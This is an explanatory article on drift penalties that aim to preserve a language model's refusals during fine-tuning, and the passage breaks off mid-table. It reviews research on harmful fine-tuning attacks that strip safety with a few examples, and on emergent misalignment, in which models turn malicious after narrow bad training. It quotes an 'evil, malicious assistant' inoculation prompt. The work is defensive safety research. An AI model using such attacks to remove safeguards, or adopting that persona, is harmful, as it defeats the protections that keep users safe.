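# Penalising embedding drift during fine-tuning to preserve a language model's refusals

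## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals, and what a drift penalty is

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. A company that wants the model for a particular job often trains it further on its own data. This extra training, called fine-tuning, tends to weaken the model's refusals, and can do so even when the data contains nothing harmful.

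A drift penalty is one of the defences. It adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's internal vectors move away, or drift, from those of a frozen copy made before fine-tuning (the aligned model). The hope is that if the model's vectors for a harmful request stay much the same, it will still refuse the request. Researchers disagree about how far this holds.

### Layers and hidden states

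A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, a small network then transforms each vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a request of twenty tokens produces 640 hidden states. Papers also call hidden states embeddings, activations or representations, so "embedding drift" and "activation drift" usually mean the same thing.

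Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write $h_\ell(x)$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the point where the answer to prompt $x$ begins. The last of these states decides the next token. The model compares it with a vector $w_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, give the comparison as a plain dot product:

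$$\text{score}(t) = h_{\text{final}}^\top w_t$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. So when someone asks for help with a burglary, whether the model starts its answer with "I cannot" or "Sure" depends on which of those tokens scores higher against one vector of a few thousand numbers.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The data for fine-tuning consists of pairs, a prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model should learn to give. Training lowers the task loss, which for one pair is

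$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability it gives each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before. At each step the training program takes a batch of pairs and nudges the weights in whatever direction makes those answers more probable. Nothing in the formula concerns refusals. A change that improves the maths answers a little and ruins the refusals counts as an improvement.

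Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices on top of them. For a weight matrix $W$ the model then uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in which $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, the rank $r$ is their shared narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is cheap, and it limits the ways in which the weights can change. It puts no direct limit on how far the hidden states move.

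### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers train it to refuse harmful ones in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model on these pairs as they would on any others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces answers, and training reinforces those that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate rating model and raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The requests a model learns to refuse never match the harmful ones exactly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal, the rejection of innocent requests, to harmless phrases in the training prompts that the model comes to associate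 with refusing.

Refusal is also a shallow habit. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the version of the model without refusal training, which gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate fell to 2.1%, so most of what refusal training had changed was the first few words. They suggest this is because training never rewards the model for stopping partway through a harmful answer: people do not write example answers that start to help with a crime and then stop, and a model that always opens with an apology never starts a harmful answer during RLHF.

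### What fine-tuning does to the habit

This line of work began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested models that are now outdated. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. Afterwards, a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible rating to the model's responses to 88.8% of harmful instructions, up from 1.8%. Harmless data also did damage, but less. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised the share of worst-rated responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

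The effect persists in newer models. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey with entries into 2026, lists a case from August 2025 in which training on data for AI agents reduced safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another harmless instruction set, and a safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of that fall came late, after most of the change in the weights. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several attacks, also found that purely harmless samples can be enough to weaken safety.

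The size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, then measured its attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests it complies with, and its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Measure (%) | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
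| Full | Attack success rate | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Full | MMLU | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| LoRA | Attack success rate | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| LoRA | MMLU | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |

The headline figure of 75.4% comes from a crude training setup that also lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 13 points. With 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning left the model close to guessing. The LoRA result is more worrying for anyone who runs such a service, because after 5,000 harmless examples the model retained nearly all its knowledge but complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

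Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even without the few odd examples that push the weights directly against the refusal training, though such examples make the damage worse. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients, the weight changes that training on them would make, least resembled those of harmful data. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

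They argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer acts on that recognition. They applied the model's output step to the hidden state at every layer to see which words scored highest. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words climbed earlier and higher. Copying the aligned model's last-layer hidden state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any computation remains after the last layer that could undo the copy. Better evidence is that, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. Such a fast recovery would be unlikely if training had wiped out the model's knowledge.

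Fine-tuning may weaken refusals easily because they depend on the first few tokens of the response, which leaves little for training to change. In the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, six gradient steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

### Who trains, on what data, and how researchers keep score

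Nearly all the defences assume fine-tuning as a service, in which a user uploads a dataset, the provider trains its own aligned model on it, and the user accesses the result through the provider's servers. The user controls only the data, while the provider sets the loss, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A drift penalty needs this arrangement, or at least a trainer willing to apply it, because anyone who downloads a model's weights and trains them can leave the penalty out.

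Researchers test two situations. In one, a well-meaning user supplies harmless data, such as maths problems or film reviews labelled by sentiment. In the other, a share $p$ of the user's examples, often 10%, are harmful. Huang and colleagues treat the harmless case as $p = 0$ and point out that a user with $p > 0$ need not be an attacker, since some people never check the data they collect. The provider cannot tell in advance which kind of user it has. It has some harmful prompts of its own to use in the defence, and a fair test keeps these separate from the user's.

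Safety results come in two forms. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marks as harmful. The attack success rate, in the version of Guo and colleagues, is

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge marks the answer to } x \text{ as unsafe}\right]$$

for a set $H$ of harmful requests, with another language model as the judge. Lower is safer for both, and the two are close relatives, but different prompts and different judges stand behind them, so a 10 on one is not a 10 on the other. The judges also err. Huang and colleagues checked the classifier that comes with BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions and answers, and which many of these papers use for the harmful score. It missed 7.71% of harmful examples and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If that second rate carried over to refusals, a model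 that never once complied would still score between 3 and 4.

Fine-tuning accuracy measures how well the model does the task the user wanted. It is usually the percentage of correct labels or final answers, or, for open-ended writing, how often the model's answers beat another model's. It doesn't measure whether the model has become less safe. *Lisa* (2024) reports that 5% harmful data raised the harmful score of a Llama-2 model by more than 15 points while accuracy stayed about the same. Neither score detects over-refusal well, because a model that refuses every request that sounds faintly alarming can still have a low harmful score and solve maths problems.

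Comparing results between papers requires care even when the set-ups look alike. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, and Lu and colleagues both fine-tuned a model with no defence on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, with GSM8K as the task. The first group measured a harmful score of 27.6 on Llama3-8B (15.1 with clean data), and the second measured 71.1 on Llama3.1-8B. The first group trained all the weights for 5 passes through the data, while the second trained LoRA matrices for 20 passes at twice the learning rate. A defence that ends at a harmful score of 15 has therefore lowered it by 12.6 points in the first case and 56.1 in the second.

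### The general objective

A provider that runs the training can step in at several places. It can work on the data, by filtering out harmful examples or mixing in refusals. It can constrain the weights, keeping the parameters themselves close to those of the aligned model. It can constrain the outputs, keeping the probabilities of the next token close, for instance with a KL penalty. A drift penalty acts between the weights and the outputs, on the hidden states:

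$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} d\big(h_\theta(x),\, h_{\text{aligned}}(x)\big)$$

Here $X$ is a set of inputs, $d$ is a measure of distance, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much drift counts relative to the task loss. In Lu and colleagues' version, the provider first runs the aligned model on eight harmful prompts and stores the final hidden state for each. At every training step, it computes the task loss on a batch of user data and runs the current model on the same eight prompts. It then adds 50 times the average squared distance from the stored states to the task loss, and updates the model's weights to reduce the total.

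At the start of training the two models are identical, so drift is zero, and with a squared distance the gradient of the penalty is zero too. The first update therefore depends only on the task loss. The penalty starts pulling the hidden states back towards the aligned model only once they have moved, and the pull tends to strengthen as they move further, so it limits drift without preventing it.

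The formula leaves five things open, and the designs differ mainly in how they settle them.

- The measure of distance. Squared Euclidean distance counts every change in the vector, while cosine distance ignores a change in its length.
- The part of the hidden state. A penalty can hold all 4,096 numbers, or only the component along a refusal direction, a direction that influences whether the model refuses, or a set of selected features. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, take the last course and constrain the weights besides.
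- The inputs. On the user's own data the penalty and the task pull at the same hidden states. On anchor prompts, harmful requests that the provider keeps for the purpose, they collide less, but the provider then has to trust that holding a few requests in place protects all the others.
- The layers, which may be all of them, a chosen few, or only the last.
- The penalty weight. At $\lambda = 0$ the user gets ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very large value the model may learn little. The number means nothing without its distance: if one paper sums squared differences over 4,096 numbers and another averages them, the same $\lambda$ is 4,096 times stronger in the first. Some papers write $\alpha$ for it, which has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in LoRA.

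## How drift is measured

To measure drift, researchers run the same prompt through the fine-tuned model and the frozen copy, take the hidden state at the same layer and token from each, and subtract:

$$\Delta h(x) = h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{aligned}}(x)$$

The result is a vector, but a penalty must be a single number. The several ways to convert the vector to a number can differ on which of two changes is larger, and some give zero for changes that could wreck the model's refusals.

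### Distance, cosine and projection

Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squares of the differences:

$$\|\Delta h\|^2 = \sum_i (\Delta h_i)^2$$

The distance between a hidden state before and after fine-tuning measures how far the state has moved, but not in which direction. It also depends on how large the numbers in the original hidden state were, which varies between models and layers.

Cosine similarity compares where the two vectors point:

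$$\cos(h_\theta, h_{\text{aligned}}) = \frac{h_\theta^\top h_{\text{aligned}}}{\|h_\theta\|\,\|h_{\text{aligned}}\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to compare refusal directions and track their rotation during training.

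Projection keeps only the part of the movement that lies along a chosen direction. If $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the projection of a hidden state and its change are

$$p(x) = r^\top h(x), \qquad \Delta p(x) = r^\top \Delta h(x)$$

A negative change means that the state has moved away from refusal. Any movement at right angles to $r$ drops out.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction is (1, 0), so the refusal projection is 3. The table shows three ways fine-tuning might affect this hidden state.

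| Change | New state | Distance moved | Cosine with old state | Refusal projection | Projection ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Add (0, 3) | (3, 7) | 3 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.39 |
| Add (−2, 0) | (1, 4) | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Halve | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

Adding (0, 3) to the state moves it a distance of 3 and leaves the refusal projection at 3. Adding (−2, 0) moves it a distance of only 2 but cuts the projection to 1. A penalty on distance would therefore penalise the first change more, even though the second does more damage to refusal. Halving the state also halves the projection, but does not affect cosine similarity.

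The last column comes from *RefusalGuard*, which tracks the cosine between a hidden state and its projection, which equals the length of the projection divided by the length of the state. This ratio matters because Llama and Qwen models rescale the state to a standard size before each layer processes it, so a refusal component can lose influence just because the rest of the state has grown. By this measure, adding (0, 3) does some harm after all, though less than adding (−2, 0).

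The choice of direction determines what a projection measures. The usual refusal direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction meant to separate refusing from complying. It pairs each of 520 harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and, separately, with a compliant answer, then takes the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal without weakening its recognition of harm, so projections onto the two directions may not change together.

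Averaging across layers can also hide movement, because shifts towards refusal and shifts away from it cancel out. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on harmless reasoning data, the average movement along their refusal direction in layers 20 to 26 was −0.013, but the average absolute movement was 0.47.

### Several directions at once

If refusal depends on $k$ directions rather than one, they can form the columns of a matrix $B_0$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then $B_0^\top h$ gives the hidden state's $k$ coordinates in the refusal subspace, and the share of the movement that falls inside it is

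$$\text{share} = \frac{\|B_0^\top \Delta h\|}{\|\Delta h\|}$$

*RefusalGuard* applies this ratio to the change that the task gradient would make to a harmful prompt's hidden state. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, apply it to the movement that has already happened, averaging the numerator and denominator over prompts. They studied guard models, which screen requests for other models, and found a share of 0.65 in one called WildGuard after harmless fine-tuning. A random movement in 4,096 dimensions would put a share of only about 0.09 inside their 32-dimensional subspace. But they built the subspace from just 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones. Those prompts can differ from one another in at most 57 directions, and the subspace keeps 32 of them, so many of the 32 probably have more to do with topic and phrasing than with safety.

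The share uses the aligned model's subspace throughout. To find out whether the subspace itself has turned, *RefusalGuard* extracts a new one, $B_t$, from the fine-tuned model and compares the two:

$$\text{subspace drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

The norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the best-matched directions of the two subspaces. If both subspaces are two-dimensional, and they share one direction while their other directions are at right angles, the drift is 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

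This formula contains no hidden states, so its value would not change if the hidden states of every harmful prompt lost their refusal component while the subspace stayed fixed. If the subspace and the hidden states instead rotate together, and later layers adjust, projections onto the old subspace fall even though the model may refuse as before.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states. It takes $n$ prompts and puts their hidden states in the rows of two matrices, $X$ for the aligned model and $Y$ for the fine-tuned one. After subtracting the mean of each column, the linear version is

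$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to make a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of prompts, then take the cosine between the two tables. The result runs from 0 to 1, and 1 − CKA serves as a measure of drift.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA stays the same if all hidden states rotate together or grow by the same factor. This is useful for comparing unrelated networks, whose axes need not match, but it is a drawback here because the later layers of a fine-tuned model may still depend on the old axes. CKA also subtracts the mean hidden state, which causes a worse problem. If fine-tuning added (−2, 0) to the hidden state of every harmful prompt, each state's refusal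 projection would fall by two, but CKA on those prompts would still be exactly 1.

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a case in which moving one input's representation reduced CKA between two otherwise identical sets almost to zero, although the classes stayed just as easy to separate. In another case, CKA stayed high after researchers had removed enough of a representation to reduce the model's accuracy by over 15 percent. Irrelevant noise can also lower the score, according to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero between networks that compute the same function. The score also depends on the number of prompts because the usual estimate is biased. *Do Wide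 and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) replaces it with an estimate that does not depend on the batch size.

Hossain and colleagues report most of these measures side by side. They also use a Fisher score, which divides the distance between the mean harmful and mean harmless hidden states by the spread within the two groups:

$$\text{FS} = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

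They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, with these results at the last layer:

| Measure | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, before → after (%) | 85 → 0 | 5 → 15 | 35 → 5 |
| Distance moved inside the subspace | 48.64 | 45.99 | 17.21 |
| Cosine with the original states | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Fisher score, before → after | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
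| CKA with the original states | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

They conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety better than distance does, but the table gives little support for this. WildGuard moved the least and still lost most of its refusals, but raw distances can't be compared across models. CKA is the same for LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard, although LlamaGuard-3 refused more after training and WildGuard refused less. In both models, the Fisher score changed in the opposite direction to the refusal rate. Granite Guardian fits their conclusion best, but its row of zeros may come from a numerical fault, since a layer that gave a zero vector for every prompt would produce the same row. The refusal rates also rest on a keyword search and 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% means it went from seven refusals to one.

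### The same measure on different inputs

Drift measures different things on task data, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. Some drift on task data is part of learning the task, since a model that gives better maths answers has to process maths problems differently. Drift on harmless prompts from outside the task shows how far training has changed the model in general, for instance in the format of its answers. Only drift on harmful prompts measures change in cases where the model has to decide whether to refuse.

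Zhu and colleagues compared the last two directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 reasoning examples and computed 1 − CKA at every layer, once on 300 harmful requests and once on 300 harmless Alpaca prompts. At layer 23 of the 3B model, drift was 0.181 on the harmful prompts and 0.080 on the harmless ones, a ratio of 2.27. At layer 24 of the 7B model, the ratio was 0.70 because drift was greater on the harmless prompts. Averaging over all layers and prompts would have hidden these differences. The ratio can be misleading when both drifts are too small to mean much. At layer 2 of the 3B model, it was 2.17, but the drifts were only about 0.01 and 0.005.

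Zhu and colleagues penalise movement along their direction only on the maths reasoning data, with the aim of limiting it on harmful prompts too. They argue that the limit must carry over because LoRA adds the same weight change $\Delta W$ whatever the input. This does not follow, because the movement for an input vector $v$ is $\Delta W v$, which can be zero for every vector in that data and large for others. In the 7B model the limit did carry over, and average movement on harmful prompts in the penalised layers went from −7.08 to 0.05. This result covers one model and one dataset, so a provider would have to check it again for any other.

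### Drift in behaviour and in hidden states

In the broadest comparison so far, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or programming. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after training, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence) and stated desire for power. Some runs used ordinary supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, and others used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the correct ones.

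Supervised fine-tuning changed the behaviour scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning changed them by 1.53. The supervised changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, with about as many improvements as deteriorations. The gap between the methods may be partly due to the training settings, since the supervised runs used two to four times the learning rate and more than twice as many steps.

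In a further set of runs, on two of the models, they added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z \mid x)}\right]$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $z$. The table covers 112 combinations of model, task and detailed score. "Within 5 points" means that a statistical test could confirm the score had changed by less than 5 points.

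| KL weight β | Average change (points) | Clearly shifted | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

A small penalty weight had very little effect, and the largest roughly halved the average change. The penalty pulls scores back towards the aligned model's scores whether they rose or fell, so it also undoes improvements.

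For the hidden states, Elcock and colleagues took seven of the behaviours and found, for each, the layer that best separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. They then compared the gap between the two group means before and after training:

$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\|\mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{aligned}}}$$

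A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning shrank the gap for refusal, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. With the KL penalty, the refusal ratio in a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on maths rose from 0.87 at a penalty weight of β = 0.05 to 0.92 at higher weights. The ratio measures only the length of the gap, so it would stay at 1 if the gap rotated by 90 degrees or if both groups moved together away from refusal.

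Across models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), the change in the refusal gap correlated with the change in refusal behaviour at 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92). For the other six behaviours, the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. The hidden states' distance from the aligned model predicted behaviour less well. During supervised fine-tuning, this distance kept growing even while some behaviours, such as sycophancy, partly recovered.

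### What a correlation can show

A correlation of 0.81 is good enough to make the refusal gap worth monitoring. A shrinking gap during a training run is a reason to stop and test the model's refusals. But the correlation doesn't establish a safe level of drift, and it is weaker evidence than it appears. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and task only once. Their confidence interval is probably too narrow, because they use the usual formula, which assumes independent points.

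A correlation between drift and harmful output doesn't establish that drift is the cause. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) saw drift and the harmful score rise together as they added harmful data, and conjectured that drift breaks alignment. But the harmful data could have caused both increases. *RefusalGuard* reports a test with ten harmful examples in which the refusal projection fell while subspace drift and attack success rose. All three changed over the same few steps, so the test can't show which of the first two changes, if either, made the attacks succeed.

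Comparing prompts within one model avoids some of this, since the training is the same for every prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that a prompt's movement along their direction correlated with the change in how harmful the answer was, with rank correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. They counted only the prompts whose harm rating had changed, about a third of the 300. They interpret the correlations as linking movement away from refusal to more harm. Since they define that movement as negative, this holds only if they subtracted the later harm rating from the earlier one, and they don't say whether they did. If they subtracted the other way, the positive correlations would mean that answers became more harmful where the hidden states had moved towards refusal.

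Changing the drift on purpose is a better test. The KL runs come close, since raising β brought both the behaviour and the refusal gap back towards the aligned model. But the KL penalty acts on the outputs, so it could have produced both effects without one causing the other. Zhu and colleagues intervened on the hidden states directly. Penalising drift in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model nearly eliminated movement along their direction in those layers, but the later layers kept moving. The model still fulfilled 18.7% of harmful requests, compared with 20.3% without the penalty and 10.0% before fine-tuning.

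A correlation between drift and harm found in ordinary training may also break down once training penalises drift. The optimiser then favours changes that reduce the task loss without increasing measured drift, and if the task data is harmful, those can include changes that remove refusals. Lu and colleagues report such a case, in which harm rose while average drift stayed almost constant.

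## Penalising change in the whole hidden state

The most direct approach is to penalise change in the whole hidden state, without first identifying which part of it matters for refusals. The best-known example is LDIFS ("ℓ2 distance in feature space"). Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, designed it to stop image models forgetting what they could already recognise, and it did that well. It had no visible effect on safety in a later test on a language model, but the penalty used there was probably too weak to do anything.

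### How LDIFS works

At each training step, LDIFS runs the model and its frozen copy on the same batch of training examples. From each model it takes the hidden states of all tokens at several layers and joins them into one long vector, $\Phi(x)$. It then adds the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over the $N$ examples, to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\text{frozen}}(x_i)\|^2$$

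Mukhoti and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and their captions. The version they used most turns an image into 50 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 38,400 numbers per layer. LDIFS takes these from five points in the network, scales each set to length 1, and joins the five sets into a vector of 192,000 numbers.

The scaling changes what the penalty measures. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

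$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

so the original LDIFS is really a penalty on lost cosine similarity at each of the five points. It ignores changes in overall length, and it can't exceed 4 at any point, or 20 in total, however far the model drifts. Mukhoti and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 and settled on λ = 10.

### What it preserved in image models

The experiments concerned forgotten concepts, not refusals. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten image-classification tasks, one at a time, and measured how much worse it became at the others. They froze the fine-tuned network, trained a simple linear classifier on its output for each of the other tasks, and compared the accuracy with that of a classifier trained the same way on the original network.

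They also tested L2SP, which penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original weights, $\lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the fine-tuned task, then the average change on the other tasks in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned on | No penalty | Weight distance | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photos | 98.9 / −3.75 | 98.2 / −0.85 | 98.2 / +1.32 |
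| Traffic signs | 98.5 / −0.94 | 95.0 / +1.18 | 97.8 / +1.27 |
| House numbers | 97.5 / −8.73 | 96.5 / −2.11 | 97.0 / −0.29 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 82.1 / −0.87 | 80.8 / −0.10 | 82.2 / +0.35 |

LDIFS preserved the other tasks best in eight of the ten cases, and it never lowered the score on the fine-tuned task by as much as one point. The weight penalty also prevented forgetting well, but it lowered the score on traffic signs by 3.5 points. Two networks can have very different weights and compute nearly the same thing, so a penalty on weights blocks some harmless changes.

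One of these runs applied LDIFS only to satellite photos, but the network's hidden states for everyday objects and traffic signs also stayed close to the original. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that computing the penalty on the training data alone can be enough to preserve behaviour on other data. They also found that penalising only the last layer worked less well, because the earlier layers still drifted.

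This may not carry over to refusals. A new linear classifier can find information wherever fine-tuning has left it, so the test measures whether the network still contains the information. A fine-tuned language model may still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it, and a new classifier trained on its hidden states would not reveal that.

### A test on emergent misalignment

The test on a language model concerned emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

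Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of 5,400 bad examples: insecure code, and subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. They used LoRA and one pass through the data, and compared these defences:

- LDIFS, on hidden states from every fifth layer, with λ = 1.
- A KL penalty on the next-token probabilities, with λ = 0.1. With LoRA this needs no second copy of the model, since switching off the added matrices gives back the aligned one.
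- Persona-vector steering, which adds a vector associated with "evil" behaviour to the hidden states during training and removes it afterwards. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the bad behaviour, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
- Inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to misbehave, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", in front of the training prompts. The model should then learn to misbehave only when told to.
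- Mixed-in safety data, which adds harmless questions with good answers, equal to 5% of the training set. In one version the examples come at random from a public collection. In another, a selection step picks the most useful ones.

To measure general misalignment, they asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also asked each model held-out questions from the training subject, where more bad answers meant it had learned its task better.

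| Defence | Code | Law | Medicine | Security | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 51.73 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 51.27 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 35.77 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 29.67 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 | 52.47 |
| Random safety data | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 52.00 |
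| Selected safety data | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 52.35 |

The four middle columns give general misalignment (%) after training on each dataset, and the last column is for the models trained on medical advice. LDIFS had no effect distinguishable from noise. The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset, but the model also learned less of the medical task. The last column matters because a defence that slows the learning of bad medical advice may also slow the learning of useful tasks.

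Most of these scores come from a single run. For the KL penalty on legal advice, the paper reports general misalignment as 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another, at the same penalty weight. Differences of about one percentage point between defences therefore mean little, but the gap between 20% and 2% is large enough to rely on.

An earlier version of the paper also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the LoRA weights after training by projecting some of them onto the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base. SafeLoRA did not prevent emergent misalignment either.

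### Why LDIFS had no effect

Kaczér and colleagues tried five penalty weights for both LDIFS and the KL penalty. These are the results on the medical data, with general misalignment first and bad answers to medical questions second:

| λ | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 21.17 / 52.43 | 15.38 / 53.43 |
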